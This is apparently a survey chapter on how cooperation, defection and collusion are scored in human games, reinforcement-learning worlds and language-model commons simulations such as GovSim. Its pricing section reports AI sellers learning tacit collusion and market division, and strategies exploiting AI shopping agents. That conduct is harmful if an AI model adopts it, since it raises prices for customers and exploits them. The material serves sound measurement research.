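Even after careful training, people give more to human partners than to computers, which is evidence of some real concern for other people. But the raw contribution is not a reliable measure of that concern. A better score would subtract what a person gives to computers from what the same person gives to humans. In the Lausanne data, this reduces the score from 34% of the tokens to about 4%. This score could be too low if some people treat computers as if they were human. An experimenter can run the same check on an AI agent by replacing its partners with programs that gain nothing from its help.

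### Shared resources in real time

In a public goods game, the experimenter knows what each token does. Other experiments give up this knowledge to resemble real resource problems more closely. Janssen, Holahan, Lee and Ostrom (2010) had groups of people collect tokens worth money by moving figures around a screen. New tokens grew next to existing ones, so a group that collected them too quickly destroyed its own income. In some rounds the players could send messages, and in some they could pay to reduce another player's earnings. Players used this punishment, but it increased the group's harvest only when they could also communicate. In earlier experiments with simpler games, punishment alone had often raised the group's gross earnings.

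The difference suggests that results from simple games may not carry over to richer ones. In *Beyond the Matrix*, Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024) raise this as a general concern about research on people and their environment. They write that most experiments use a few discrete actions and outcomes and leave little room to vary the environment or the mental demands of the task.

The richer setting makes individual cooperation harder to score. The group's harvest is easy to count, but a player who leaves tokens on the screen may be conserving them or may just be slow with the keyboard. To tell which, the experimenter would need to measure each player's speed separately, for example in a round where each player has a field alone.

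### Coding what people say

Messages can help to resolve such doubts, because they may show what the players agreed. On the broken-agreement view of defection, this is exactly what a tester has to know. To turn messages into data, researchers usually write a list of categories, such as promises, threats and proposals, and have at least two people assign the messages to them independently. (Language models now also do such work.)

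The coders' rate of agreement can be misleading when a category is rare. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 messages as promises but have only two of these in common. They still agree on 84 messages, because they both leave 82 unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if each coder had assigned the same number of labels at random. Here $p_e = 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$, so kappa is only 0.11.

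Houser and Xiao (2011) replaced trained coders with a larger group of readers and paid each reader whose classification matched the most popular one. This rewards readers for finding the meaning most people would see in a message, which is probably the one its recipient saw. But neither method shows whether the sender meant it.

Players' own explanations have a similar weakness. *The Collective Benefits of Feeling Good and Letting Go* looked for positive emotion and inhibition in what 4,218 people wrote about how they made their decisions in games where they could keep or share 40 cents. They wrote after playing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons.

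### Shrimp traps and other field measures

Outside the laboratory, researchers look for an everyday action that has a similar effect to contributing. Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011) found one among Brazilian fishers who share a lake. Shrimpers choose the size of the holes in their traps. Larger holes let small shrimp escape and grow, which reduces the shrimper's catch today but leaves more for everybody later. Mesh size has the same effect for those who fish with nets.

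Fishers who contributed more in a laboratory public goods game used larger holes or meshes. So did fishers who were more patient in a separate experiment on choosing between money now and money later. This makes sense because a shrimper who uses large holes also protects his own future catch. Patience didn't predict contributions in the laboratory game, where there were no future gains to protect. Hole size therefore reflects both concern for others and concern for one's own future, which the researchers could see only because they had measured both cooperation and patience.

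One match between a game and a field measure doesn't show that games predict behaviour in general. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) had the same people play several games, observed them in field situations that called for helping or giving, and asked about their past behaviour. The games explained little of what people did in the field or what they reported about their past. Their review of earlier studies also found that the link between behaviour in the laboratory and in the field was often weak or absent.

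Part of the trouble may be that one game and one good deed are both noisy measurements. If a person's behaviour varies from day to day, the correlation between two measures is lower than the correlation between the dispositions behind them:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y},$$

where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no noise. Say the true correlation is 0.6 and both reliabilities are 0.3. The observed correlation is then only 0.18. Averaging seven independent measurements of each kind would raise the reliabilities to 0.75 and the observed correlation to 0.45.

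Xinghua Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) found such an improvement when they recorded people's everyday helping for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. A single game predicted a single act of help poorly, but averages over many games and many acts matched much better. Games may therefore help estimate how helpful someone generally is, even if they are poor predictors of what that person will do on a particular occasion. But averaging doesn't remove the confusion problem, because a player who misunderstands the rules in the same way every time will still produce a very reliable score.

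### Measuring collusion between pricing algorithms

To measure how far sellers cooperate in keeping prices high, economists compare their profits with two benchmarks. Competitive profit is what a seller earns when every seller charges its best price given the others' prices, which is a Nash equilibrium of a single round. Monopoly profit is what it earns if the sellers choose prices to maximise their joint profit. The collusion index is

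$$\Delta = \frac{\pi_{\text{observed}} - \pi_{\text{competitive}}}{\pi_{\text{monopoly}} - \pi_{\text{competitive}}}.$$

It is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level.

Take two sellers with no production costs. A seller that charges $p$ while its rival charges $q$ sells $12 - 2p + q$ units a month. Its best price is $(12 + q)/4$, so under competition both charge 4, sell 8 units and earn 32. Their joint profit is highest if both charge 6, sell 6 units and earn 36. If an economist observes both charging 5, each sells 7 units and earns 35, and the index is

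$$\Delta = \frac{35 - 32}{36 - 32} = 0.75.$$

At an index of 0.75, the sellers earn only 9% more than they would under competition, even though 0.75 sounds like near-complete collusion. Calculating the index also requires knowing the sellers' costs. If each unit actually costs 1.5 to make, the competitive price is 5 and the correct index is zero. A laboratory economist knows the costs and the demand because she chose them, but someone studying a real market from outside has to estimate both.

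Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used this index in simulated markets where the sellers were Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't instructed to collude, but in the main experiments their index was typically between 0.7 and 0.9.

High prices alone don't show that sellers are colluding. The pricing programs might have stopped experimenting before they found that a price cut would be profitable, or a seller might follow a fixed markup rule without considering its rivals. Economists usually call it collusion only if each seller keeps its price up because the others would respond to a cut. One way to check is to force a seller to cut its price and see how the others respond.

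In the example, a seller that drops from 5 to 4.25 earns about 36.1 that month instead of 35. If the rival responds and both then spend a month at 4, the first seller loses 3, which is more than the 1.1 it gained. A price cut by the rival is not enough to show punishment, because even a seller that only ever chooses its best price for the coming month would respond to 4.25 by cutting to about 4.06. If both sellers behaved like this, prices would settle at 4. A return to 5 after a period of low prices is therefore much stronger evidence that the sellers' strategies support the high price. Calvano and colleagues found this pattern when they forced one seller to cut its price. The rival cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to their earlier prices.

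Researchers can't usually force a price cut in a real market, so they look for other comparisons. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. Better demand forecasting is an unlikely explanation, because it should help a single adopter too, but the evidence of collusion is still indirect.

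Language models have replaced Q-learning in much of the recent work. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes Fish and colleagues' experiments as testing whether language-model sellers reach high prices without instructions to collude, and by what mechanism. The sellers quickly reached high prices without such instructions. Changing seemingly harmless phrases in the prompt affected how high prices went, so an index measured with one prompt may not hold for the same model with another. Fish and colleagues also studied how the models reacted in situations that didn't arise in normal play, and found that concerns about price wars helped keep prices up.

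Sellers can also collude by dividing the market. *Institutional AI* (2026) replicates a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms sold several goods and could remember earlier rounds. The firms came to specialise in different goods without communicating directly. To detect this, an observer has to look at who sells what as well as at profits. The same paper reports on work in which platforms and sellers had no agreement but independently learned strategies that together harm customers by exploiting the biases of their AI shopping agents.

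*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) is about markets where the sellers run on different language models. In these markets, an average index can hide an unequal result. In the example above, suppose one seller keeps charging 4.25 and the other 5. The first earns about 36.1 and the second about 31.3. Their average profit gives an index of 0.42, which looks like moderate collusion, but the second seller earns less than it would under competition.

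## Labelling behaviour as cooperative or defecting in simulated worlds

Cooperative actions are harder to identify in a simulated world where agents walk about and pick fruit than in a market with two sellers, where the higher price is clearly the more collusive one. In 2017, Leibo and colleagues designed a method for simulated worlds like this. It sorts whole policies as cooperative or defecting, using a behaviour that is easy to count, and then estimates a payoff matrix by simulation.

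### From a count to a payoff matrix

The tester starts by choosing a behavioural proxy, an observable quantity that stands for cooperation or defection. If two agents compete for apples and can knock each other out with a beam, the proxy might be how often a policy fires. Call this rate $\alpha(\pi)$ for a policy $\pi$. The tester then sets a lower threshold $\alpha_c$ and a higher threshold $\alpha_d$, which define a set of cooperative policies $\Pi^C$ and a set of defecting policies $\Pi^D$:

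$$\pi \in \Pi^C \iff \alpha(\pi) < \alpha_c, \qquad \pi \in \Pi^D \iff \alpha(\pi) > \alpha_d.$$

If the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.2 shots per step, a policy that fires on 2% of steps is cooperative, one that fires on 30% is defecting, and one that fires on 10% gets no label. Leibo and colleagues leave this gap because they see cooperativeness as a matter of degree, so a policy in the middle is not a clear case of either. But their results then don't cover these middle policies, which may include the ones agents usually learn.

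Next, the tester draws policies from the two sets, has them play each other in every combination, and averages their rewards over many episodes. Two cooperative policies give R, two defecting ones give P, and a mixed pair gives both S and T. The result is an empirical payoff matrix. With invented numbers for the apple world, it might look like this:

| | Rarely fires | Often fires |
|---|---|---|
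| **Rarely fires** | 50, 50 | 15, 70 |
| **Often fires** | 70, 15 | 30, 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with frequent firing as defection.

Formally, a sequential social dilemma is a Markov game together with two disjoint sets of policies, $\Pi^C$ and $\Pi^D$. From at least one starting state, policies from these sets must produce an empirical payoff matrix that meets the four conditions for a social dilemma. The sets are part of the definition, so the same world can be a dilemma under one way of sorting policies and not under another.

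### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues tried the method on two small video games. Pairs of neural networks played the games and learned by a form of Q-learning, the trial-and-error method used by the pricing programs described earlier. Each network learned only from its own reward.

In Gathering, an apple is worth one point and grows back after a fixed delay. Agents can fire a beam, and an agent hit twice drops out for a set time. Hitting another agent earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself for a while. The proxy for defection was the number of shots divided by the time both agents were in play. Agents learned to fire more when apples were scarcer and when the time-outs were longer.

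In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a set radius earns a reward, which is larger if both are there. The proxy for cooperation was the average number of wolves per capture, which rose with the radius and with the bonus for hunting together. Some pairs met first and then hunted as a team. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. The proxy counts both strategies as cooperation, but one based on particular movements might not.

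To build their payoff matrices, Leibo and colleagues took cooperative policies from settings that encouraged cooperation, such as plentiful apples with short time-outs, and defecting policies from the opposite settings. They then matched these policies against each other under a range of conditions. They didn't use numerical thresholds to build the matrices. When Gathering was a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Wolfpack also produced prisoner's dilemmas, along with games of Chicken and Stag Hunt.

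When Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, the agents fired more in Gathering and hunted together more in Wolfpack, even though both games had the payoff matrix of a prisoner's dilemma. This is probably because hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, while hunting as a pair takes more skill than hunting alone. The payoff matrices don't predict this difference because they show what each policy earns but not how hard it is to learn.

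The result also casts doubt on the proxies. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) describes the larger networks in Gathering as behaving less cooperatively. However, a small network that rarely fires may be bad at aiming, and a wolf that hunts alone may be unable to coordinate. Both proxies mix propensity with capability, so an incompetent agent in Gathering can look cooperative. A tester could check for this by rewarding the agent for hits. If it still can't learn to hit anyone, its low firing rate is poor evidence of restraint.

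The results are now mainly of historical interest, because these agents were tiny networks that learned each game from scratch, but the games and the method are still in use. *SocialJax* (2025), a test suite for agents that learn by trial and error, keeps the idea of disjoint cooperating and defecting sets. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses Gathering with policies written by language models, and describes the use of the beam as aggression.

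### Schelling diagrams

A payoff matrix becomes unwieldy in larger groups. With five players and two kinds of policy, it has 32 cells. If the players are interchangeable, though, only the number of cooperators matters. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) therefore bases its definition of a social dilemma for larger groups on the Schelling diagram, which has two curves. When $\ell$ of the other players cooperate, one curve shows a player's payoff for cooperating, $R_c(\ell+1)$, and the other shows the payoff for defecting, $R_d(\ell)$. The number in brackets is the total number of cooperators.

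Take five agents that share a river and an orchard, as in Hughes and colleagues' game Cleanup. Apples grow only if somebody cleans the river. Suppose that with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 cleaners, each agent has time to pick 0, 12, 20, 25, 26 or 27 apples, but that cleaning costs an agent the time it takes to pick six. The diagram then plots these numbers:

| Other agents cleaning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
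| **Payoff if it cleans** | 6 | 14 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
| **Payoff if it doesn't** | 0 | 12 | 20 | 25 | 26 |

An agent does better by cleaning if at most one other agent is cleaning, and worse if two or more are. Self-interested agents would therefore settle at two cleaners, because a cleaner who stopped would get 12 instead of 14, and another agent who joined them would get 19 instead of 20.

Hughes and colleagues require that an agent get more when all cooperate than when all defect (here 21 against 0) or when it cooperates alone (21 against 6). They also require greed or fear. This example has greed, because an agent that stops cleaning while the other four continue gets 26 instead of 21. It has no fear, because a lone cleaner gets 6 and would get nothing if it stopped.

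The example therefore counts as a sequential social dilemma. But the group's total is 88 apples with two cleaners, 107 with three and 105 with all five. Once three agents are cleaning, the other two are doing what is best for the group by not cleaning, although the diagram labels them defectors.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which the group's total payoff must rise whenever an agent switches from defecting to cooperating. This excludes the river example and one of the three existing games the paper tested, Externality Mushrooms. In that game, a red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2, split among all five agents. An agent that eats green gets less at first, but eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so it gains later when the others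 eat the new ones. Agents were generally better off with the cooperative policies, and the group's total was highest when one agent defected. A strength of the method is that it gets payoffs from simulation, which can reveal that a designer was wrong about the incentives.

A diagram still requires labelled policies, which researchers obtain in different ways. Hughes and colleagues altered the environment so that defectors in Cleanup could not clean and cooperators in a second game, Harvest, could not pick apples where few were left. Willis and colleagues mostly used training. Defectors learned only from their own rewards, while cooperators also received a share of one another's. The difference in behaviour could be modest. In Cleanup, both kinds of agent tended to clean, but cooperators typically started at a lower level of pollution.

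With language models, a tester can assign the roles in a prompt. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) told some copies of GPT-6-Luna to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score. In their version of Harvest, an agent scored higher in the selfish role than in the cooperative one, however many of the others had the cooperative role. Their version of Cleanup had greed without fear, like the example above. These labels reflect the tester's instructions, so an agent that tries to help but does it badly still counts as a cooperator.

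Two shared curves are not enough when agents have different abilities or rewards. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) states the conditions for two-player dilemmas separately for each agent. For example, each agent must get a higher payoff from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection.

### One beam, several meanings

With any of these methods, the experimenter decides what counts as defection before measuring it. Treating the beam as aggression is reasonable in Gathering, where apples grow back on a timer and picking them can't ruin the orchard. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) gave twelve agents a beam in an orchard where apples instead grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a bare patch never recovers during the episode.

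The agents soon stopped using the beam, which brought them no benefit at first, and became better at picking apples. Before long they were stripping the orchard about halfway through each episode. They eventually collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. A tester who counted beam shots would have classed these agents as cooperative while they destroyed the resource they all depended on.

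Later in training, the agents began to shoot one another, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. An agent that is shot is out for 25 steps and picks nothing, which gives the apples time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents learned to harvest much less sustainably. The shooting was still self-interested, because it let agents take apples that others would have taken. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes the recovery to the exclusion of competitors, not to voluntary restraint. So neither a low nor a high firing rate is evidence of cooperation in this orchard.

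Agents can also use the beam to enforce restraint. Hughes and colleagues used a version of Harvest in which the beam is a fine that takes one point from the shooter and 50 from the target. They trained some agents to dislike earning less than others, a simple model of envy. Even one such agent among five could protect the orchard by fining the agents that picked too much, although the fines took many points from the group. Labelling agents by how often they fire would mark this agent as the defector.

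An agent's firing rate also depends on its partner. With a peaceful partner, a policy that never fires first but always fires back has a rate of zero, the same as a policy that never fires, so no threshold can separate the two. Yet they can produce different payoff matrices. In the apple example, the peaceful policy earned 15 against an agent that often fires. If the retaliator earns 35 against the same agent and limits it to 55, the game is Chicken rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because a cooperator facing a defector earns more than it would by defecting too (35 instead of 30).

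The tester also has to choose the thresholds, because nothing in the simulated world determines them. If the tester raises the lower threshold from 0.05 to 0.12, the policy that fires on 10% of steps is labelled a cooperator, and the average payoffs may change. The tester can at least repeat the analysis with several thresholds and report whether the type of game stays the same.

Counts can miss help as well as harm. In their river game, Guo and colleagues measure how widely a team shares the cleaning by the effective number of cleaners,

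$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2},$$

where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the waste tiles that the team clears. The result is 5 if five agents clear equal amounts and 1 if one agent clears everything. Shares of 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0% give 3.3.

This number fell over five trials for nearly every model. That could mean either free-riding or a sensible division of labour, so Guo and colleagues also looked at the total amount of cleaning. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept both their total cleaning and their earnings high, which suggests they were dividing the labour. Teams of GPT-6-Sol cleaned less and earned less in later trials, which suggests free-riding.

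But the count includes only tiles that an agent clears completely, and in this game agents must lighten dark waste in two steps before they can clear it. In one trial, an agent saw one teammate clear twelve tiles, a second do the last lightening step on eleven, and a third do the first step on four. The second and third teammates get no credit for this work, even though nobody can clear dark waste without it.

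### Counting departures from a plan

Turner suggested looking for defections from a desired strategy profile as a way to fix experiments like Leibo and colleagues'. The tester uses simulation, rather than a count of shots, to check whether switching to another policy produces personal gain and social loss, Turner's two conditions for defection.

In the apple example, an agent that starts firing often at a peaceful partner raises its own payoff from 50 to 70 and lowers the total from 100 to 85, so it defects. An agent that fires at empty ground, and so picks 48 apples instead of 50, does not defect, however often it fires. An agent that never fires but overharvests a shared orchard does defect if it gains and the group loses. The tester no longer has to guess in advance how an agent will do harm.

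The label can still depend on which profile is chosen. Suppose the plan in the river example is for three agents to clean. A cleaner that quits gets 20 apples instead of 19, but the total falls from 107 to 88, so quitting is a defection. If the plan is for four agents to clean, a cleaner that quits gets 25 apples instead of 20, and the total rises from 106 to 107. Quitting is then not a defection, even though the agent gains more from it than under the three-cleaner plan.

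A plan in which no agent fires the beam can also be bad for the group. Perolat and colleagues drew a Schelling diagram comparing agents that use the beam with agents that don't. Agents that used it always got a higher payoff, but the average payoff was highest when five of the twelve agents used it. So if no agent uses the beam and then five take it up one at a time, at least one of those switches must raise the group's total payoff. If every agent's payoff counts equally, that switch is not a defection.

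Turner's test can also require a lot of simulation. If the group's total varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 20, a tester needs about 800 episodes of each profile before a difference of 2 in the averages equals two standard errors. The result applies only to one switch with one set of partners, so it doesn't show how the agent would treat other partners. In worlds without rewards, such as those of Smith and colleagues, a tester can still count behaviours but can't apply Turner's test.

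## Inferring cooperation from group results

Many researchers infer cooperation from how the group fares, without examining individual actions or checking each change of policy against a plan. They measure how much the group earns, how evenly it shares the earnings, and whether a common resource survives. This requires only a record of what each agent received and when, not labels for actions or policies. But groups can succeed without cooperating, and they can fail for reasons other than selfishness.

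### Four scores for an orchard

Perolat and colleagues used four scores to describe the groups in their orchard. Suppose $N$ agents play for $T$ steps and agent $i$ collects a total reward of $R_i$. The scores, which they average over episodes, are:

- Efficiency, the group's reward per step: $U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i R_i$.
- Equality, which is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality: $E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N\sum_i R_i}$. It is 1 if all agents earn the same and $1/N$ if one agent earns everything.
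- Sustainability, the average time at which agents collect rewards: $S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i t_i$, where $t_i$ is the average number of the steps on which agent $i$ picks an apple.
- Peace, the average number of agents in play: $P = \frac{NT - K}{T}$, where $K$ is the number of steps that agents spend knocked out by the beam, added up over all agents.

For example, if twelve agents play for 1,000 steps and 120 hits each remove an agent for 25 steps, peace drops from 12 to 9.

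Total reward is the usual measure of success for an agent that learns alone. Perolat and colleagues thought no single number could measure success for a group whose interests partly conflict. The fishery example shows why. The table omits their peace measure because agents at the lake have no beam to fire at each other.

| What the five fishers do | Efficiency (tons per month) | Equality | Sustainability (average month) |
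|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes 10 tons a month | 50 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Each asks for 11 tons a month | 16 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Nobody fishes until month twelve, then they split the lake | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| One takes 30 tons a month, four take 5 | 50 | 0.6 | 6.5 |

The group that waits until month twelve has the best sustainability score and the smallest catch. Three of the four groups are perfectly equal, including the one that destroys the lake by asking for eleven tons each.

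In the orchard, shooting let the harvest recover. It raised efficiency and sustainability but lowered peace. Equality was lower on maps where agents could more easily keep others out of an area. In one experiment, only one of the twelve agents could shoot. It took over a small territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more apples than the others.

### GovSim and its results with recent models

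GovSim applies similar scores to language models. Its fishery uses the lake described earlier. Each month, the agents fish privately, then learn what each of them caught and discuss it in ordinary language. If the stock falls below five tons, the lake collapses for good. GovSim also has a pasture and a river that factories pollute, both with the same arithmetic as the lake.

GovSim measures survival time (the number of months before collapse) and survival rate (the share of runs that last all twelve months) instead of sustainability and peace. Its efficiency score is the total catch as a percentage of 600 tons, or 50 tons a month for a year.

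Recent models often preserve the lake's fish stock, but how often depends heavily on the setup. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version where each agent needs seven tons a month and drops out permanently if its catch and savings can't cover this. With a plentiful lake, 52.5% of the groups completed the year without anyone starving. This rose to 75% when the agents could also propose laws, written as short programs, and vote on them, though the increase was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake's capacity shrank until it could no longer feed all five agents, almost every group failed, with or without laws.

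How long the agents survive also depends on the story they are given. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed the discussions and had five copies of Qwen3.5-35B play 50 games of each scenario. The agents lasted an average of 5.6 months as fishers, 2.6 as shepherds and 1.4 as factory owners. When the researchers added instructions to work out from the description whether the agents were competing for the same thing, and if so how to divide it, the averages rose to 11.9, 8.6 and 10.1 months. The model was the same throughout, so a GovSim score depends on the prompt and the story as well as the model.

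Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four copies of a model draw on a shared pool of money for up to twelve rounds, without discussion. When the copies had equal power, groups of GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each preserved the pool in all five runs, while groups of o4-mini did so in two. In another version, one copy was a "king" that saw what the others took and could then take as much of the rest as it liked. With a king, GPT-5 groups failed in every run, while GPT-4o groups still preserved the pool in every run.

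GPT-4o-mini did far worse in GovSim's fishery. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) found in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* that it emptied the lake in the first month of every run. One likely reason is that an agent gives up less by holding back in Borah's game, where it earns 33 cents for each dollar it takes and 25 cents for each dollar that anyone leaves in the pool.

Curvo and colleagues also repeated the fishery three times with each of eight original models. The same models succeeded and failed as in 2024. DeepSeek-V3, which they added, survived all twelve months in every run.

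The original results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues found that most models usually emptied the resource in the first month. GPT-4o did best, surviving in eight of fifteen runs (53.3%). To test how GPT-4o would cope with a greedy newcomer, they gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into a routine, then added a fifth with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell to 33.3%. The difference is only three runs and could be chance, but the average catch per agent also fell, from 66 tons to 35. In one of the successful runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

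### What the scores hide

If one fisher takes 30 tons a month and the other four take 5 each, survival and efficiency are perfect and equality is 0.6. Equality is also 0.6 if the five take 20, 15, 10, 5 and 0 tons. One fisher gets nothing in the second case, whereas in the first, the four with small catches each land 60 tons over the year, three times their security value. None of the scores shows who lost out, or whether the fishers with small catches gave up their share willingly or had no choice.

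A group can also score high on equality while destroying the resource it shares. In the original tests, Llama-3-70B scored 90.7 out of 100 on equality but destroyed the resource in the first month. In the replication, GPT-4o-mini scored 100 because each agent caught exactly 20 tons before the lake collapsed. Survival is a flawed measure too, because it doesn't penalise waste. GPT-4o kept the lake from collapsing all year in every run of the replication, but caught only 59% of what the lake could have supplied.

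GovSim's over-use score is supposed to count unsustainable actions. As Piatti and colleagues print it, the formula is

$$o = \frac{\sum_i \sum_t \mathbb{1}\left(r^i_t > f(t)\right)}{N m},$$

where $r^i_t$ is agent $i$'s catch in month $t$, $m$ is the survival time, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold $f(t)$ is the most that the whole group can take without shrinking next month's stock, which is 50 tons for a full lake. The formula therefore compares one agent's catch with the whole group's limit. If five agents take 20 tons each, they empty the lake with no over-use recorded.

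The published results don't fit this formula. Llama-3-70B never got past the first month. The lake holds 100 tons that month, so at most one of the five catches can exceed 50 tons, and over-use can be no higher than 20%. The paper reports 38.7%. The software may count what agents asked for instead of what they caught, or it may use a limit below 50 tons.

Borah compares each agent's catch with an equal share of the group's limit (ten tons in the fishery) and reports the results separately for kings and their subjects. This shows who takes more than their share. But it treats a catch of 11 tons the same as a catch of 100, and it counts a fisher who takes 14 tons as overusing the lake even if the other four take only 9 each and the stock is stable.

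A score copied from one game can also mislead in another. Borah kept GovSim's definition of efficiency, which scores groups higher for taking the full sustainable amount. But every agent in Borah's game earns from money left in the pool, so a group can earn more by taking less. When agents had equal power, GPT-5 groups had a perfect efficiency score and GPT-4o groups scored 0.81, yet the GPT-4o groups earned more on average ($1,052 against $925).

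Groups can have different outcomes even when their survival rates are identical. In Rehm's harshest lake, 27.5% of groups completed the year without starvation when agents could reason at length before acting, the same share as when the group instead started with a treasury of 100 units. Rehm's survival score doesn't count exile as starvation, and all eleven successful groups with lengthy reasoning had reduced their membership. Of the eleven successful groups with a treasury, ten kept all five members and used the treasury to support them.

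A group's score also can't simply be attributed to its individual members. Curvo and colleagues ran the fishery with groups that mixed different models. In a group of one GPT-4o-mini agent and four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the GPT-4o-mini agent took too many fish at first, then cut back after the others suggested a limit, and the fish stock survived in every run. With three GPT-4o-mini agents and two DeepSeek-V3 agents, the stock collapsed in the first month. DeepSeek-V3 was part of both groups, so neither result measures how cooperative it is.

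### Greed, fear or bad arithmetic

A lake shared by five fishers can collapse in the first month because they are greedy, but also because they are afraid or make an arithmetic mistake. A fisher who expects the others to take everything does best by asking for everything too, since a fifth of the lake is better than nothing. A fisher who correctly works out that the group can safely take 50 tons, but forgets to divide by five, will ask for all 50.

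Piatti and colleagues tested the models' arithmetic with four tests of 150 problems each. They then calculated the share of variation in the models' average GovSim survival times that accuracy explained ($R^2$).

| What the model had to do | $R^2$ with survival time |
|---|---|
| Work out how the resource changes | 0.69 |
| Choose a sustainable catch on its own | 0.92 |
| Calculate the sustainable limit, assuming equal catches | 0.76 |
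| Calculate that limit from its own beliefs about the others | 0.82 |

These results suggest that many of the 2024 models failed because they couldn't predict the consequences of their catches. But larger models tend to be better at most things, so skill and survival could rise together without one causing the other. The test with the highest $R^2$ also measures more than skill, because the model has to choose a catch. A model that correctly identified the limit but chose to exceed it would fail too.

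When Piatti and colleagues added a sentence warning agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated limit, survival increased by four months on average. In the replication, the same sentence increased GPT-4o-mini's survival from one month to twelve. These gains fit the arithmetic explanation, because the agents no longer had to calculate the limit, but the agents may also have read the sentence as a hint about how to behave.

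Arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the fishery as a shared house where housemates must clear rubbish as it piles up, keeping the mathematics the same. Only three of eleven models survived every run of the fishery, but eight survived every run of the house. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns in the house, but never in the fishery. Models that fail in the fishery may therefore be able to do the calculation but not recognize that it's needed, or they may have learned norms about chores that they don't apply to fishing.

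Borah also tested whether models could work out how much an agent could sustainably take. GPT-4o-mini answered every question correctly, but when one copy of it had a king's power, the pool collapsed within two rounds, so a lack of that skill can't explain the collapse. When agents had equal power, o4-mini was the only model that didn't reliably preserve the pool, and it also had the lowest score on these questions, 82%. Borah compared only six models, so this could be a coincidence.

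Predicting what the other agents will do doesn't necessarily help either. Yuan and colleagues tried several prompts that told agents to make such predictions, and with one of them, average survival in GovSim dropped from 3.2 months to 2.0. The researchers suggest that agents harvested first because they expected the others to harvest, in which case even a correct prediction can make a collapse more likely.

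Impatience is another possibility. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) share an energy reserve that refills more slowly when it is low. Each agent had to keep its own electricity running, and the agents couldn't communicate. All three models preserved the reserve when energy was plentiful and drained it when demand exceeded its maximum refill rate.

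The researchers then calculated what ideal decision-makers would have done. A planner serving the whole group would have sustained the reserve, but so would four users who each cared only about their own supply, provided they gave enough weight to the future. The models seemed to behave more like selfish users who cared less about later rounds. Since selfish but patient users would have saved the reserve, its survival wouldn't have been good evidence of concern for others either.

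### How evenly agents share the work

Equality compares what agents receive, but agents can also differ in how much they contribute. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, measured both the amount of work and its distribution in the river game Cleanup. If $L_i$ is the number of steps on which agent $i$ cleans, their two scores are

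$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i L_i, \qquad M = 1 - \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |L_i - L_j|}{2(N-1)\sum_i L_i}.$$

$C$ is the average number of agents cleaning at any time. $M$ is 1 if all agents clean equally often and 0 if one agent does all the cleaning. If five agents do 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0% of the cleaning, $M$ is 0.5. Wei and colleagues divide by $N-1$ for both $M$ and equality, where Perolat and colleagues divide by $N$. The fishers who take 30, 5, 5, 5 and 5 tons would therefore score 0.5 for equality under Wei and colleagues' formula instead of 0.6, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

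In one experiment, pairs of agents learned the game with a cleaning beam that failed half the time. Some pairs learned from the average of the two agents' rewards, and others also had a built-in preference for equal rewards. Both groups cleaned about the same amount, with $C$ at 0.28 and 0.30. But in the pairs without the preference, one agent did all the cleaning ($M = 0$). The pairs with it shared the work fairly evenly ($M = 0.74$) and earned about 70% more reward.

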